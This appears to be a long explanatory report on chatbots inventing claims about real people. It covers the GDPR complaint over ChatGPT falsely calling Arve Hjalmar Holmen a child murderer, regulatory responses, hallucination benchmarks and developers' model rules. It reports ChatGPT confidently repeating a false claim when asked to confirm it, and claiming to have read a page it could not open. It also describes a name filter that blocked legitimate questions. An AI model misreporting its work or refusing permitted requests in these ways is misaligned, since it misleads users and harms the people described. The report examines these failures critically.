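Nobody has explained where ChatGPT's claim about the murders came from. noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing that connected Holmen's name with a killing. The Decoder could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. noyb says the answer also came up in other users' accounts, but it has not published evidence of this.

The failure to reproduce the answer counts for little, because ChatGPT had changed and its answers vary randomly. Mark Walters and the journalist in his case could not reproduce their false answer even a day later. The missing part of the conversation matters more, because Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat and noyb released only a screenshot of the accusation. If he had mentioned his sons or his home town, ChatGPT could have reused those details.

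The home town and the number of sons could also have matched by luck. Suppose that a model inventing a story about a Norwegian father gets his home town right one time in 20 and the number of his sons right one time in 30. If the two are independent, both will be right in one story in 600. Among 6,000 such stories, about ten would match, and the men in those ten would be the most alarmed and the most likely to complain.

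Either way, the true details made the answer worse, because they left no doubt about which Holmen it described and would have made the rest more convincing to a neighbour. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read the story and believe it.

### What Holmen does not have to prove

The GDPR applies to the "processing" of personal data, which covers almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person. Generating an answer about Holmen is processing even if he is the only reader, so he does not need to show publication or damage to his reputation. noyb mentions harm only as a possibility if the story reached his community.

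Holmen also does not have to prove that OpenAI was negligent or knew of the error, although lack of fault was one reason Walters lost. OpenAI's care still matters to some extent, because Article 5(1)(d) requires "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data, and OpenAI can argue that it took those steps. But the GDPR duty exists before anyone complains, while in US defamation law a company's failure to act may count against it mainly after someone has told it about the falsehood.

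In April 2024, noyb had filed an earlier complaint with Austria's data protection authority about a smaller error, a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT had given for someone. A wrong date of birth is not insulting, but it could cause a search to match the person with a namesake's criminal record. noyb did not have to show that any such harm had occurred.

A better argument for OpenAI is that the GDPR judges accuracy in light of what the data are for, and its models exist to produce plausible text. In 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities accepted that the purpose of training is not to provide accurate information, but thought that users would probably take the answers as accurate anyway. It concluded that clear warnings help to prevent misunderstanding but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't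 be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. noyb's lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli likewise said that a disclaimer does not exempt a company from the law.

Canadian regulators examined the purpose argument more closely under their own laws, which include a similar accuracy principle. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarises what it and three provincial regulators found about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They did not demand perfect accuracy. A wedding speech needs less of it than an assessment of somebody's application for a job or a flat, but OpenAI let people use ChatGPT to support such assessments and to write biographies. It had never measured how accurate these two models were about people. (Later tests have done so for other models.)

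Three of the four regulators found that OpenAI had breached the accuracy rules, though British Columbia's finding covered only certain uses. Quebec's law is narrower, and its regulator made no finding on accuracy. OpenAI disagreed with most of the report but adopted new measures, and the federal commissioner now considers the complaint conditionally resolved.

### Ireland and the Italian fine

European regulators have not yet reached such a decision about OpenAI. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company with its main establishment in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority for cross-border data processing. OpenAI's main establishment is in Dublin. noyb tried to avoid the Irish authority by complaining only about the American company. It argued that decisions about the model were made in the United States and that the Dublin office mostly did sales, with only 22 employees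 visible on LinkedIn.

Despite that argument, the case moved from Norway to Ireland, whose Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by 30 June 2025. noyb's page about the case lists no later event and still showed it as pending in November 2026, twenty months after the complaint. The complaint about the date of birth took a similar route. The timeline in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that Austria's authority decided in September 2024 that the matter was not for it alone. The Irish authority assigned it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and it was still pending late that year.

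These complaints may end without a ruling on accuracy. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a Dutch case about access to personal data that ended without a ruling. In June 2023, a person asked OpenAI for their data. OpenAI explained that its training data is not indexed by person, searched for the person's email address and found nothing, and promised to filter out their verified data in future. The person said they were still dissatisfied but later did not answer a letter from the Commission, so the Commission treated the dispute as settled in April 2025. A campaigning group like noyb is more likely to answer such a letter.

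Italy moved faster. In March 2023 its authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, partly because ChatGPT gave out false information about people. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, sets out the grounds:

- OpenAI had not reported a data breach to the Italian authority.
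- It could not show that it had identified a legal basis for training on personal data before it launched ChatGPT.
- Its privacy policy told people too little, and nothing at all about how it used personal data to train its models.
- It did not check users' ages.
- It had run an earlier information campaign without agreeing the plan with the authority.

The authority had also looked at accuracy. It considered the accuracy breach to be continuing on 15 February 2024, when the Irish regulator took over responsibility for OpenAI, so it sent that part of the file to the Irish regulator and imposed no penalty for it.

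On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision. *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that the court ruled on only one of OpenAI's ten grounds, jurisdiction. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before Ireland took over. The court held that the entire case should have moved to Ireland, whether or not the breaches were continuing, and did not consider whether OpenAI had committed them. Accuracy was not part of the fine, so neither the fine nor its annulment helps predict the outcome of Holmen's complaint.

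### Does a model hold personal data?

Sardeli also argued that a company cannot just "hide" false information from users while still processing it "internally". Her argument assumes that the model contains the false information. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that models store no personal data. If so, people have rights over the training text and the answers, but not over the model.

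One of the Hamburg authority's reasons is that a model handles text in fragments, so it contains only pieces such as "Mü" and "ller" and no sentence about a person called Mia Müller. Binns and Edwards reply that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 treat "Müller" as a single unit. More importantly, they add, a model represents each unit differently depending on the words around it, so "Müller" after "Gerd" in a sentence about a goal points to one particular footballer.

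The authority also argued that training turns text into abstract numbers and loses the reference to individuals. But saving a document as a PDF or encrypting it also turns text into numbers, and an encrypted file is still personal data for a company that has the key. The authority described what a model learns as linguistic patterns, but Binns and Edwards answer that a pattern can contain a fact about someone, for example when the name "Obama" regularly follows a mention of the winner of the 2008 US presidential election.

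These replies are convincing for people who appear often in the training text. Binns and Edwards concede that the authority may be right about people with no online presence. A model might generate "Mia Müller has lied" only because it associates "Mia" and "Müller" separately with other people who lied. In that case, Binns and Edwards might agree that the sentence does not refer to anybody.

Holmen's case may be close to this. If the training text contained little about him, ChatGPT probably put the murders together from the usual wording of crime reports and stores no statement that he killed his sons. The fear that this falsehood is still stored in the model would then be misplaced, though the model could still make up something equally bad. But the answer correctly named him, his town and his family, so it was information about him, and the accuracy principle can apply to it even if Hamburg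 is right about the model.

### Ways to correct a model

A developer has several options, and which one works depends on the type of error.

The most thorough remedy is to remove the material from the training data and train the model again. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate whom ChatGPT had described as dead, went further and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Binns and Edwards found no sign that OpenAI complied. US regulators have ordered companies to delete models in some consumer protection cases, but this would be a drastic response to one person's complaint. Retraining makes sense when the falsehood came from a page in the training data, but it would do little for Holmen. There is apparently no page about the supposed murders to remove, and removing true pages about him would leave the model with even less information about him.

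"Unlearning" techniques try to remove the influence of particular text from a model without fully retraining it. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that this is not yet feasible, because the influence of any one item spreads across billions of numbers in the model and nobody records which item changed which number. Binns and Edwards are more hopeful, but they expect a model's general performance to suffer if hundreds of thousands of people ask to be forgotten. Google received about three million such requests for its search engine in five years. The pair's estimate is rough, since researchers have mostly tested unlearning on documents rather than people.

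Editing changes the part of the network that produces a specific fact. Researchers have changed where a model places the Eiffel Tower, and the new location also appeared when a question only described a 300-metre wrought-iron tower. Editing works well for a date of birth, which has one correct value, but badly for an invented murder conviction, because there is no true version to replace it with. The developer would have to add true details about Holmen's life, giving the model more information about a private man. It would be better to fine-tune the model to reply that it has no information about him, which would also be the kind of accurate result noyb asked for.

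A filter on questions or answers is quick to install and does not change the model, but Binns and Edwards expect it to block both too much and too little.

Live search seems to have stopped the false answers about Holmen. But ChatGPT does not search every time, as the Canadian regulators point out, and a search can introduce errors too. Microsoft's Copilot falsely stated that the court reporter Martin Bernklau had committed crimes he had only reported on. Holmen now faces a similar risk, because articles about his complaint put his name next to the word "murder", and an inaccurate summary of them could repeat the accusation.

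The practical way to check a correction is to ask about the person many times in different words. Suppose engineers ask 200 varied questions about Holmen and the false murder story never appears. A model that still produced the story 1.5% of the time would pass this test only about one time in 20. Passing is therefore good evidence that the company took a reasonable step, though the story could still return.

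### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped working when they mentioned David Mayer. Reporters and users soon found five more such names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* describes tests in which typing one of the names at any point in a conversation produced the reply "I'm unable to produce a response". According to an Ars Technica report copied in the AI Incident Database, the cause was a hard-coded filter that stopped the answer before it reached the user. Willison (2024), a software developer, noted that the names caused no trouble for programmers who used OpenAI's models directly. The filter was therefore part of the ChatGPT app, and the models could still generate the names.

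At least two of the blocks appear to have followed false accusations. TechSpot reports that OpenAI blocked the name of Hood, the Australian whistleblower, after he threatened to sue. ChatGPT had falsely linked Turley, a law professor, to sexual harassment, citing a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Others may have asked OpenAI to restrict information about them. Scorza sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority, and Zittrain has spoken extensively about the right to be forgotten. According to a TechCrunch report that Mind Matters quotes, OpenAI said only that an internal privacy tool had flagged David Mayer's name.

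David Mayer is a common name, so one flag affected everyone who shared it, as well as anyone who wanted help with a letter to one of them. If one of 200 people with the name asks for privacy, a filter on the name also stops ChatGPT from discussing the other 199. TechRound points out that this makes ordinary tasks unreliable. The filter also let people interfere with ChatGPT by putting a blocked name into a document or picture they did not want it to process.

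The filter also blocked legitimate questions about the people it was meant to protect. A student could not use ChatGPT to summarise a debate in which Turley had argued publicly against impeaching Donald Trump. Hood was also worse off, because users could no longer learn from ChatGPT that he had reported the bribery.

OpenAI soon unblocked the name David Mayer. *Entrepreneur* reports that ChatGPT then said the name could refer to several people and asked which one the user meant. For a common name, this is much better than an error message. It also protects the person who wanted privacy, as long as ChatGPT does not then give out his details.

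### Correction before silence

When a user shows a model that it has made an error about someone, the model should correct it. Canadian investigators found that ChatGPT did not always do this. It had falsely said that an academic had taken part in a research project, and when the investigators asked it to confirm this, it confidently repeated the claim. When a user asks a model to confirm a fact, the model should look for a source.

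If the model finds no support for a claim, it should withdraw the claim and everything that depends on it. If ChatGPT had apologised to Holmen and said that somebody else had killed the two boys, it would have cleared him of murder but still told him that his sons were dead.

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it corrects or blocks information only if it can verify, for example through an email address, that the information relates to the person asking. This verification often fails for people with common names. It makes sense when someone asks to see or delete data, because otherwise a stranger could obtain or erase another person's information. It makes much less sense for an invented conviction, which is false no matter who reports it. Holmen's neighbour should be able to report the murder story, and OpenAI should only have to check whether the story has a source.

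A correction is usually better than refusing to discuss the person. OpenAI has moved in this direction, telling the Canadian regulators that after a correction request it can prompt the model to search for current information about the person. For public figures, it can also block one wrong detail and leave the rest available. Blocking only the wrong detail could help private people at least as much, since an employer who looks up a job applicant and gets an error message may wonder what the applicant has to hide.

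Silence is still right for some information, such as a private person's home address, even when it is accurate. It can also be a reasonable temporary measure. If engineers cannot immediately correct a model that calls Holmen a murderer, they should block the claim until they can. After that, a user who asks whether Holmen killed his sons should get a direct answer: "No. ChatGPT invented that story in an answer to him, and he complained to Norway's data protection authority."

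## Tests of how often models invent facts about people, and when they decline to answer

Nobody knows how often ChatGPT has accused a private person of an invented crime, as it did Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Most of the false claims in the lawsuits were discovered because the victim, or someone who knew them, happened to see the answer. Developers run several tests of how often their models make things up, but these cover well-known people much better than private ones.

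### PersonQA

OpenAI's PersonQA tests a model on factual questions about public figures (Kicevski, 2025, *OpenAI’s Latest GPT Models Show Rising Hallucination Rates, Causes Remain a Mystery*). It measures accuracy, which is how often the model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate, which is how often it makes something up. The two need not add up to 100% because the model can also decline to answer.

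The 2025 results come from system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's testing and safety. Anand, of the AI company AIMon, lists an accuracy of 78% and a hallucination rate of 19% for GPT-4.5, released that February. For o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April, the figures were 36% and 48%. Kicevski gives a hallucination rate of 33% for o3, a larger reasoning model, more than double the 15% for its predecessor, o1. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, but the results show that a newer model does not always make up less about people.

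Hallucination rates are easy to misread because testers define them differently. In 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 86%, although the model answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy the firm had recorded. The 86% is how often the model guesses when it does not know the answer, as karozieminski explains on Substack. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right, so the model gave a false answer to about 37% of all questions.

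If the PersonQA figures are shares of all questions, GPT-4.5 failed to answer 22% of them correctly, including 19% for which it made something up. Artificial Analysis's method divides the second figure by the first, so GPT-4.5's hallucination rate would also be 86%. The rate for o4-mini would be lower, at 75%, even though it gave two and a half times as many false answers. Artificial Analysis's figure helps show whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, but the share of all answers that are false matters more to the people the answers describe.

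### What the 2026 system cards measure

The hallucination sections of OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no PersonQA score. They report a test built from de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI runs the new model on these conversations and checks its answers for errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. An answer with 20 claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, contains one error on average, as does an answer with 25 claims that each have a 4% chance. A longer biography can therefore do as much damage as a shorter one, even if each claim in it is more likely to be correct.

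According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the Sol version made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further substantial drop in errors. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were hard, so the results don't estimate how often ChatGPT is wrong in normal use.

The method is also a poor way to find false accusations. A user who believes an answer that falsely calls an applicant a murderer has no reason to flag it, and the applicant probably never sees it. De-identifying the conversations may remove some of the names that a test about people needs.

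OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a broader test with three sets of prompts. One resembles ordinary fact-heavy conversations, one contains errors that users flagged, and one covers "high stakes" questions, which OpenAI defines as difficult medical, legal and financial ones. A second model with web access checks the answers. None of the sets is specifically for claims about identifiable people, although a false criminal record can make someone lose a home or a job.

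### Answers from memory and answers with search

PersonQA probably measured what models could answer from memory, since a model with web search should find far more than 36% of the answers about public figures. Results with search are much better. A chart that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 includes FActScore, which splits generated biographies into separate claims and checks each one. With browsing on, the five models tested had error rates between 1.0% and 5.7%.

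These percentages are not comparable with the PersonQA results, because a biography contains many easy claims while PersonQA asks specific questions. A low error rate per claim can still leave many biographies with at least one error. If each biography makes 30 claims and errors are independent, an error rate of 1.0% per claim would put at least one error in 26% of biographies, and a rate of 5.7% would do so in about 83%.

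Search helps least when there is little to find, as is usual for a private person. A model then has to report that its search failed. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a simple test of a similar situation, in which OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a search while the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as Astra. The test is a good check for the fault in *Walters*, where ChatGPT claimed to have read a page that it could not open.

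### Private people and namesakes

The report on the Apertus 1.5 models includes a check for "private person defamation", which is unusual in testing what a model generates about people who are not famous. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) approaches the subject as a privacy problem. The researchers picked 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference, obtained their consent, and gave models and search agents only each person's name and main affiliation. Human reviewers then checked every fact in the resulting profiles. A fact counted as accurate only if it was true and explicitly associated with the right person, so a namesake's prize would count as an error. The researchers also checked whether photographs showed the right person and recorded how often each model refused.

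Consent makes this kind of checking much easier, because the subjects are identifiable and their careers are on record. But the researchers chose academics because a lot of accurate information about them is online. A plumber who shares a name with a convicted burglar would be a harder test, and is more likely to be harmed by a mistake.

*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) directly addresses namesakes. Its method extracts facts from a model and determines which belong to the same person or thing, and human evaluators check samples of those decisions. One example involves two women named Eleonora Gonzaga, one who married the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622 and another who lived a century earlier.

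The evaluators look for both false merges and false splits. A false merge treats two people as one, which would give one Eleonora the other's husband. A false split treats one person as two, which can also do harm. If a system files a man's arrest under one entry and his acquittal under another, anyone who reads only the first entry will think the case is still open. A test that counts only false merges would reward a system for splitting too much.

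*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) examines what models make up about their own users. Each model receives three facts about a person and writes personalised responses for six tasks. It then lists its claims about the user and sorts them into claims the facts support, reasonable one-step inferences, stereotypes based on a group or occupation, and fabrications. The separate category for stereotypes is useful because "She is a nurse, so she must be patient" is neither a random invention nor evidence about her. According to the study's subtitle, this kind of self-monitoring is misleading, which is another reason to doubt the Aachen judges' suggestion that Google could check a complaint by putting it to its own AI.

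### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers attribute such errors partly to birthdays being arbitrary. A model can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a birthday. If the training text mentions someone's birthday only in an obituary, or never, the model has little basis for telling the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

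The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text can be used to estimate the share that are missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a model will probably lack the answer to about 20% of similar questions. A model that has only learned to imitate the text will still produce dates for people whose birthdays it lacks, because the text is full of dates.

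Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for facts with no pattern. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears once, W the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is at least:

s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities for answers depart from their frequency in the training text. For birthdays, W is 364. If N is 100 million and s is 20%, the second and third terms subtract only about two percentage points, so a well-calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time.

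This result applies to the model before its developer trains it to be an assistant, and it does not mean that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

The theory explains invented accusations less well than invented birthdays. Everyone has a birthday, but most people have no criminal record, so the correct answer to "What crime did she commit?" is usually "None". But when a private person appears in the news, it is often because of a crime, an accident or a lawsuit. A model that imitates such text could easily follow an unfamiliar name with a crime, as may have happened to Holmen.

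Later training could teach the model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while declining to answer always scores zero. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to choose the version that guesses.

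An expanded account, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined and made far fewer errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that even with a separate hallucination test, models will keep learning to guess for as long as "the main scoreboards keep rewarding lucky guesses".

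### When a name is familiar but the facts are not

To decline at the right time, a model needs some internal signal of what it knows. Anthropic's 2025 research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, described earlier, found part of such a mechanism, in which the model declines by default and recognising a name turns that default off.

The signal responds to the name, but a model can have learned a lot about someone without learning the fact in question. For example, if the training text mentions a local councillor 40 times, but only in connection with her votes on parking, the model may name a plausible university when a user asks where she studied.

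Kalai himself may be a half-known person, since he has published a good deal but is not famous. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, without web search, all three invented one. ChatGPT named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but the wrong year. DeepSeek placed the doctorate at Harvard and Llama at MIT. We would expect this if these models shared the mechanism in Claude, but nobody has examined their internals to check.

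Questions about public figures mostly test models on names that appear often in their training data. A good test would therefore include people with very different amounts of coverage, and ask about both facts that the coverage contains and facts that it doesn't.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule under which guessing raises a model's expected score only when the model is confident enough. The test sets a confidence threshold, t, between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The question has to state the rule so that the model can take it into account.

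If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows how the expected score changes with the threshold:

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Score at 60% confidence | Score at 80% confidence | Score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
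| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The top row is ordinary accuracy, under which a model should always answer. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, a model that is 80% sure should decline. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, and the 2026 version corrects it to 3.

In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried out the idea on four models with a simple safeguard. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, it declined. The shares below follow from the published scores for questions that did not state the rule, and may be off by a percentage point or so because of rounding:

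| Model | Right / wrong / declined, without safeguard | Right / wrong / declined, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

With the safeguard, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 points and its error rate fell by 30, a very good result for anyone except a developer competing on accuracy. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero. Without it, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so each would have done better by declining every question. Newer models now exist, and at least one, GPT-6 Astra, makes far fewer errors than OpenAI's older models, but the conflict between accuracy and caution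 does not depend on the model.

A consistency check works best for errors that appear only some of the time. Nobody could reproduce the accusation against Mark Walters, so a second attempt would probably have contradicted the first. The check would have been less useful for Bing's paragraph about the two Battles, because the system repeatedly combined the same two biographies.

### A higher threshold for accusations

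A developer could apply the same rule with different thresholds for different claims about people. Kalai and colleagues do not propose this. Their framework treats all errors as equal, and they consider it impractical to match penalties to real harm because the harm depends on the question, the product and the users. But a developer can tell, without measuring the exact harm of every error, that falsely saying someone was convicted of murder is worse than giving an outdated job title.

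Suppose the threshold is 0.75 for a job title and 0.99 for an accusation of crime. If a correct claim earns 1 point, a wrong job title loses 3 points and a wrong accusation loses 99. For a model that is 90% sure of both claims, giving the job title has an expected score of 0.6, and making the accusation has an expected score of −9. The model should therefore answer "She works as a bridge engineer" and leave out the fraud conviction. Applying the threshold to each claim separately lets the model give a useful answer while omitting claims that fall below their thresholds.

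A reasonable objection is that the rule gives one point for either a true warning about a fraudster or a correct job title, though the warning can be much more useful to a user. If a right answer earns b points and a wrong one loses c, answering has a positive expected score when the model's confidence exceeds c/(b + c). With a penalty of 99 points, raising the reward for a true accusation from 1 point to 11 lowers the threshold from 99% to 90%.

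That calculation would be reasonable if the same person received the benefit and bore the risk. Here the user gets the warning, but a mistake harms a stranger who never agreed to the risk and may never find out why the landlord stopped replying. The user can often look for a court record before acting. These are good reasons to keep the threshold high and to have the model tell the user where to check.

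High thresholds are also difficult to test. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of a model's accusations are false, engineers would need to check about 300 of them and find no errors. A model also should not treat strong confidence from memory as a substitute for a source, because the user cannot inspect that confidence and all four models in the 2026 experiment were overconfident at the higher penalties. For a serious accusation, it makes more sense for the model to find a source first, then use the threshold as the minimum confidence it needs that the source is reliable and concerns the right person.

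### What the tests miss

Most of these tests check whether each statement is true on its own, so they cannot detect a misleading account made up of true statements. *HalluEntity* (2025), for example, splits generated biographies into words and short phrases and labels each one true or false against a list of already checked facts. Neutral words such as "he" and "in" count as true. The sentence about Tamsin Orrelby, the imaginary bridge engineer whom the council suspended during an investigation into falsified inspections, would get a perfect score even though it omits that she was the whistleblower, because the method has no label for missing facts.

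Testing for distortion requires human readers. Researchers could show one group the summary and another the full record, then ask both whether Orrelby falsified the inspections. A large difference between the groups' answers would reveal distortion even if every word in the summary was true. This would cost more than automatic checking, but a few hundred biographies might be enough to compare two models.

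The usual scores also don't reflect how serious the errors are. Suppose two models each make 20 errors in 1,000 answers about people, an error rate of 2%. One gets 20 birthdays wrong, and the other gets 15 wrong and invents five criminal convictions. Developers should report separate results for false accusations, private people and people who share a name, because a good average can hide a bad result for any of these.

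Finally, a test has to count useful answers that a model withholds. *Profiling for Pennies* treats refusals as a sign that a model is safe, which makes sense when someone asks for a profile of a stranger. But a patient may ask whether a surgeon has lost her licence, and the medical register may contain a clear answer. Refusing that question adds no errors to the model's score, but it may leave the patient uninformed before the operation. A better test would include questions about both the surgeon's licence and her home address, and give credit to a model that answers the first and declines the second.

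## The rules developers have written for claims about real people

A developer has to decide that a model should, for example, give out a surgeon's licence status and withhold her home address before it can test whether the model does so. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents that record such decisions, and they train their models to follow them. Both documents are mainly about how a model should treat its users. The rules that protect the people users ask about are scattered through the documents and often serve other purposes too.

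### OpenAI's Model Spec

In the version of its Model Spec dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of a mistake a model could make, and notes that social media may amplify it. Yet the section on what a model should refuse to write has no rule on defamation, although it covers privacy, hateful content and abuse. Protection against false accusations has to come from more general rules:

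| Rule | Level | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Protect people's privacy | Root | Withhold private or sensitive information, even if it is somewhere online |
| Comply with applicable laws | System | Follow local law, and tell users what kind of information it has left out and why |
| Do not lie | User | Avoid misleading users, developers or third parties, including by deliberate omission |
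| Avoid factual errors | User | Search, hedge or decline when unsure, and omit uncertain details that are not essential |
| Don't engage in abuse | User | Avoid gratuitous abuse or harassment of individuals |
| Express uncertainty | Guideline | Mention doubts that should affect what the user does |

The levels determine who can override a rule. Nobody can override a root rule, and only OpenAI can override a system rule. An explicit instruction from a user can override a user-level rule, and context alone can override a guideline.

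The privacy rule is the most definite of these. A model should give a user the mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number. It should not answer yes or no when someone asks whether a private person's number starts with a 5. The rule would protect the surgeon's home address, but it would not protect someone from an invented conviction, because a model that makes up a crime has no private information to withhold.

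The rule against lying covers deliberately leaving out information that would materially change the user's understanding. It would therefore apply if a model purposely omitted that Tamsin Orrelby, the imaginary bridge engineer, was the whistleblower in the investigation that led to her suspension. But most bad summaries are probably careless, and Italy's Court of Cassation was wise to include careless omissions in its 1984 judgment on half-truths. The rule on factual errors doesn't obviously cover such omissions, since every fact the summary states is correct.

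A bigger weakness is that an explicit instruction can override the rule against lying. A user can reasonably agree to let a model deceive him in a game, but the rule also protects third parties. Read literally, it lets the user waive that protection without their consent. OpenAI adds only that using a model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies.

The guideline on uncertainty has a similar problem because it tells the model to consider how a wrong answer could harm the user. If an employer rejects Orrelby over an invented conviction, she loses the job, but the employer may lose very little because there are other applicants. The rule on factual errors does call for extra care when a mistake could cause real-world harm, which should include harm to her. Adding "or the person described" to the guideline would be simpler.

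The rule on local law could even defeat the purpose of the law the model is following. Suppose a country required chatbots to leave out the 1994 arrest of Oreste Valbrunini, the imaginary architect whom a court acquitted. If OpenAI's other rules allowed the information, the model would have to tell the user what type of information it had removed. Telling the user that an arrest had been left out would harm Valbrunini more than saying he was acquitted. The requirement to disclose the omission makes much more sense in cases of political censorship, where users need to know that a government has kept something from them.

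OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least three times since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update of 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The first change should help with questions that assume someone's guilt, and the second applies to the failure in *Walters*.

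On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company's note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), also mentions changes to some default behaviours, so the wording or level of the 2025 rules may have changed. The Model Spec sets out OpenAI's aims, and the company acknowledged in 2025 that its released models did not yet fully follow it.

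### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic relies more on judgement. It published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was moving away from training the model on a simple list of principles. The new document explains the reasons for good behaviour so that Claude can apply them to situations it doesn't list. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions on things like weapons capable of mass casualties, but none of them concerns false statements about individuals.

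Under the constitution's strict honesty standard, Claude should basically never lie or deliberately create false impressions through true statements or selective framing. The sentence about Orrelby's suspension is a good example of selective framing, but the standard again depends on intention, so it is harder to apply to a careless summary. Claude should also convey how confident it is, and should not harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. That last duty is the closest the constitution comes to a rule protecting someone in Orrelby's position.

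The standard applies to what Claude sincerely asserts. The commentator thezvi explains in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that it exempts what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", such as those Claude makes when playing devil's advocate or a character. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that it is for the company's general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A business that buys a specialised model to screen tenants should therefore not assume that all of it applies.

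Both companies allow fiction for much the same reason. OpenAI lets a model invent government statistics for a satirical article because the user does not expect them to be true. Under his own code of honesty, thezvi accepts a false statement made as a joke only if it is harmless and the speaker clears it up within a few minutes. A model can clear up a false statement for the user, but not for someone who receives a copied paragraph a week later. So neither exemption is enough for realistic fiction about a private person, even where the law would protect it as satire.

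### A post about a neighbour

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a post for her street's Facebook group saying that Colin Marrable at number 12 stole her bicycle. (Marrable is imaginary.) She gives no other details.

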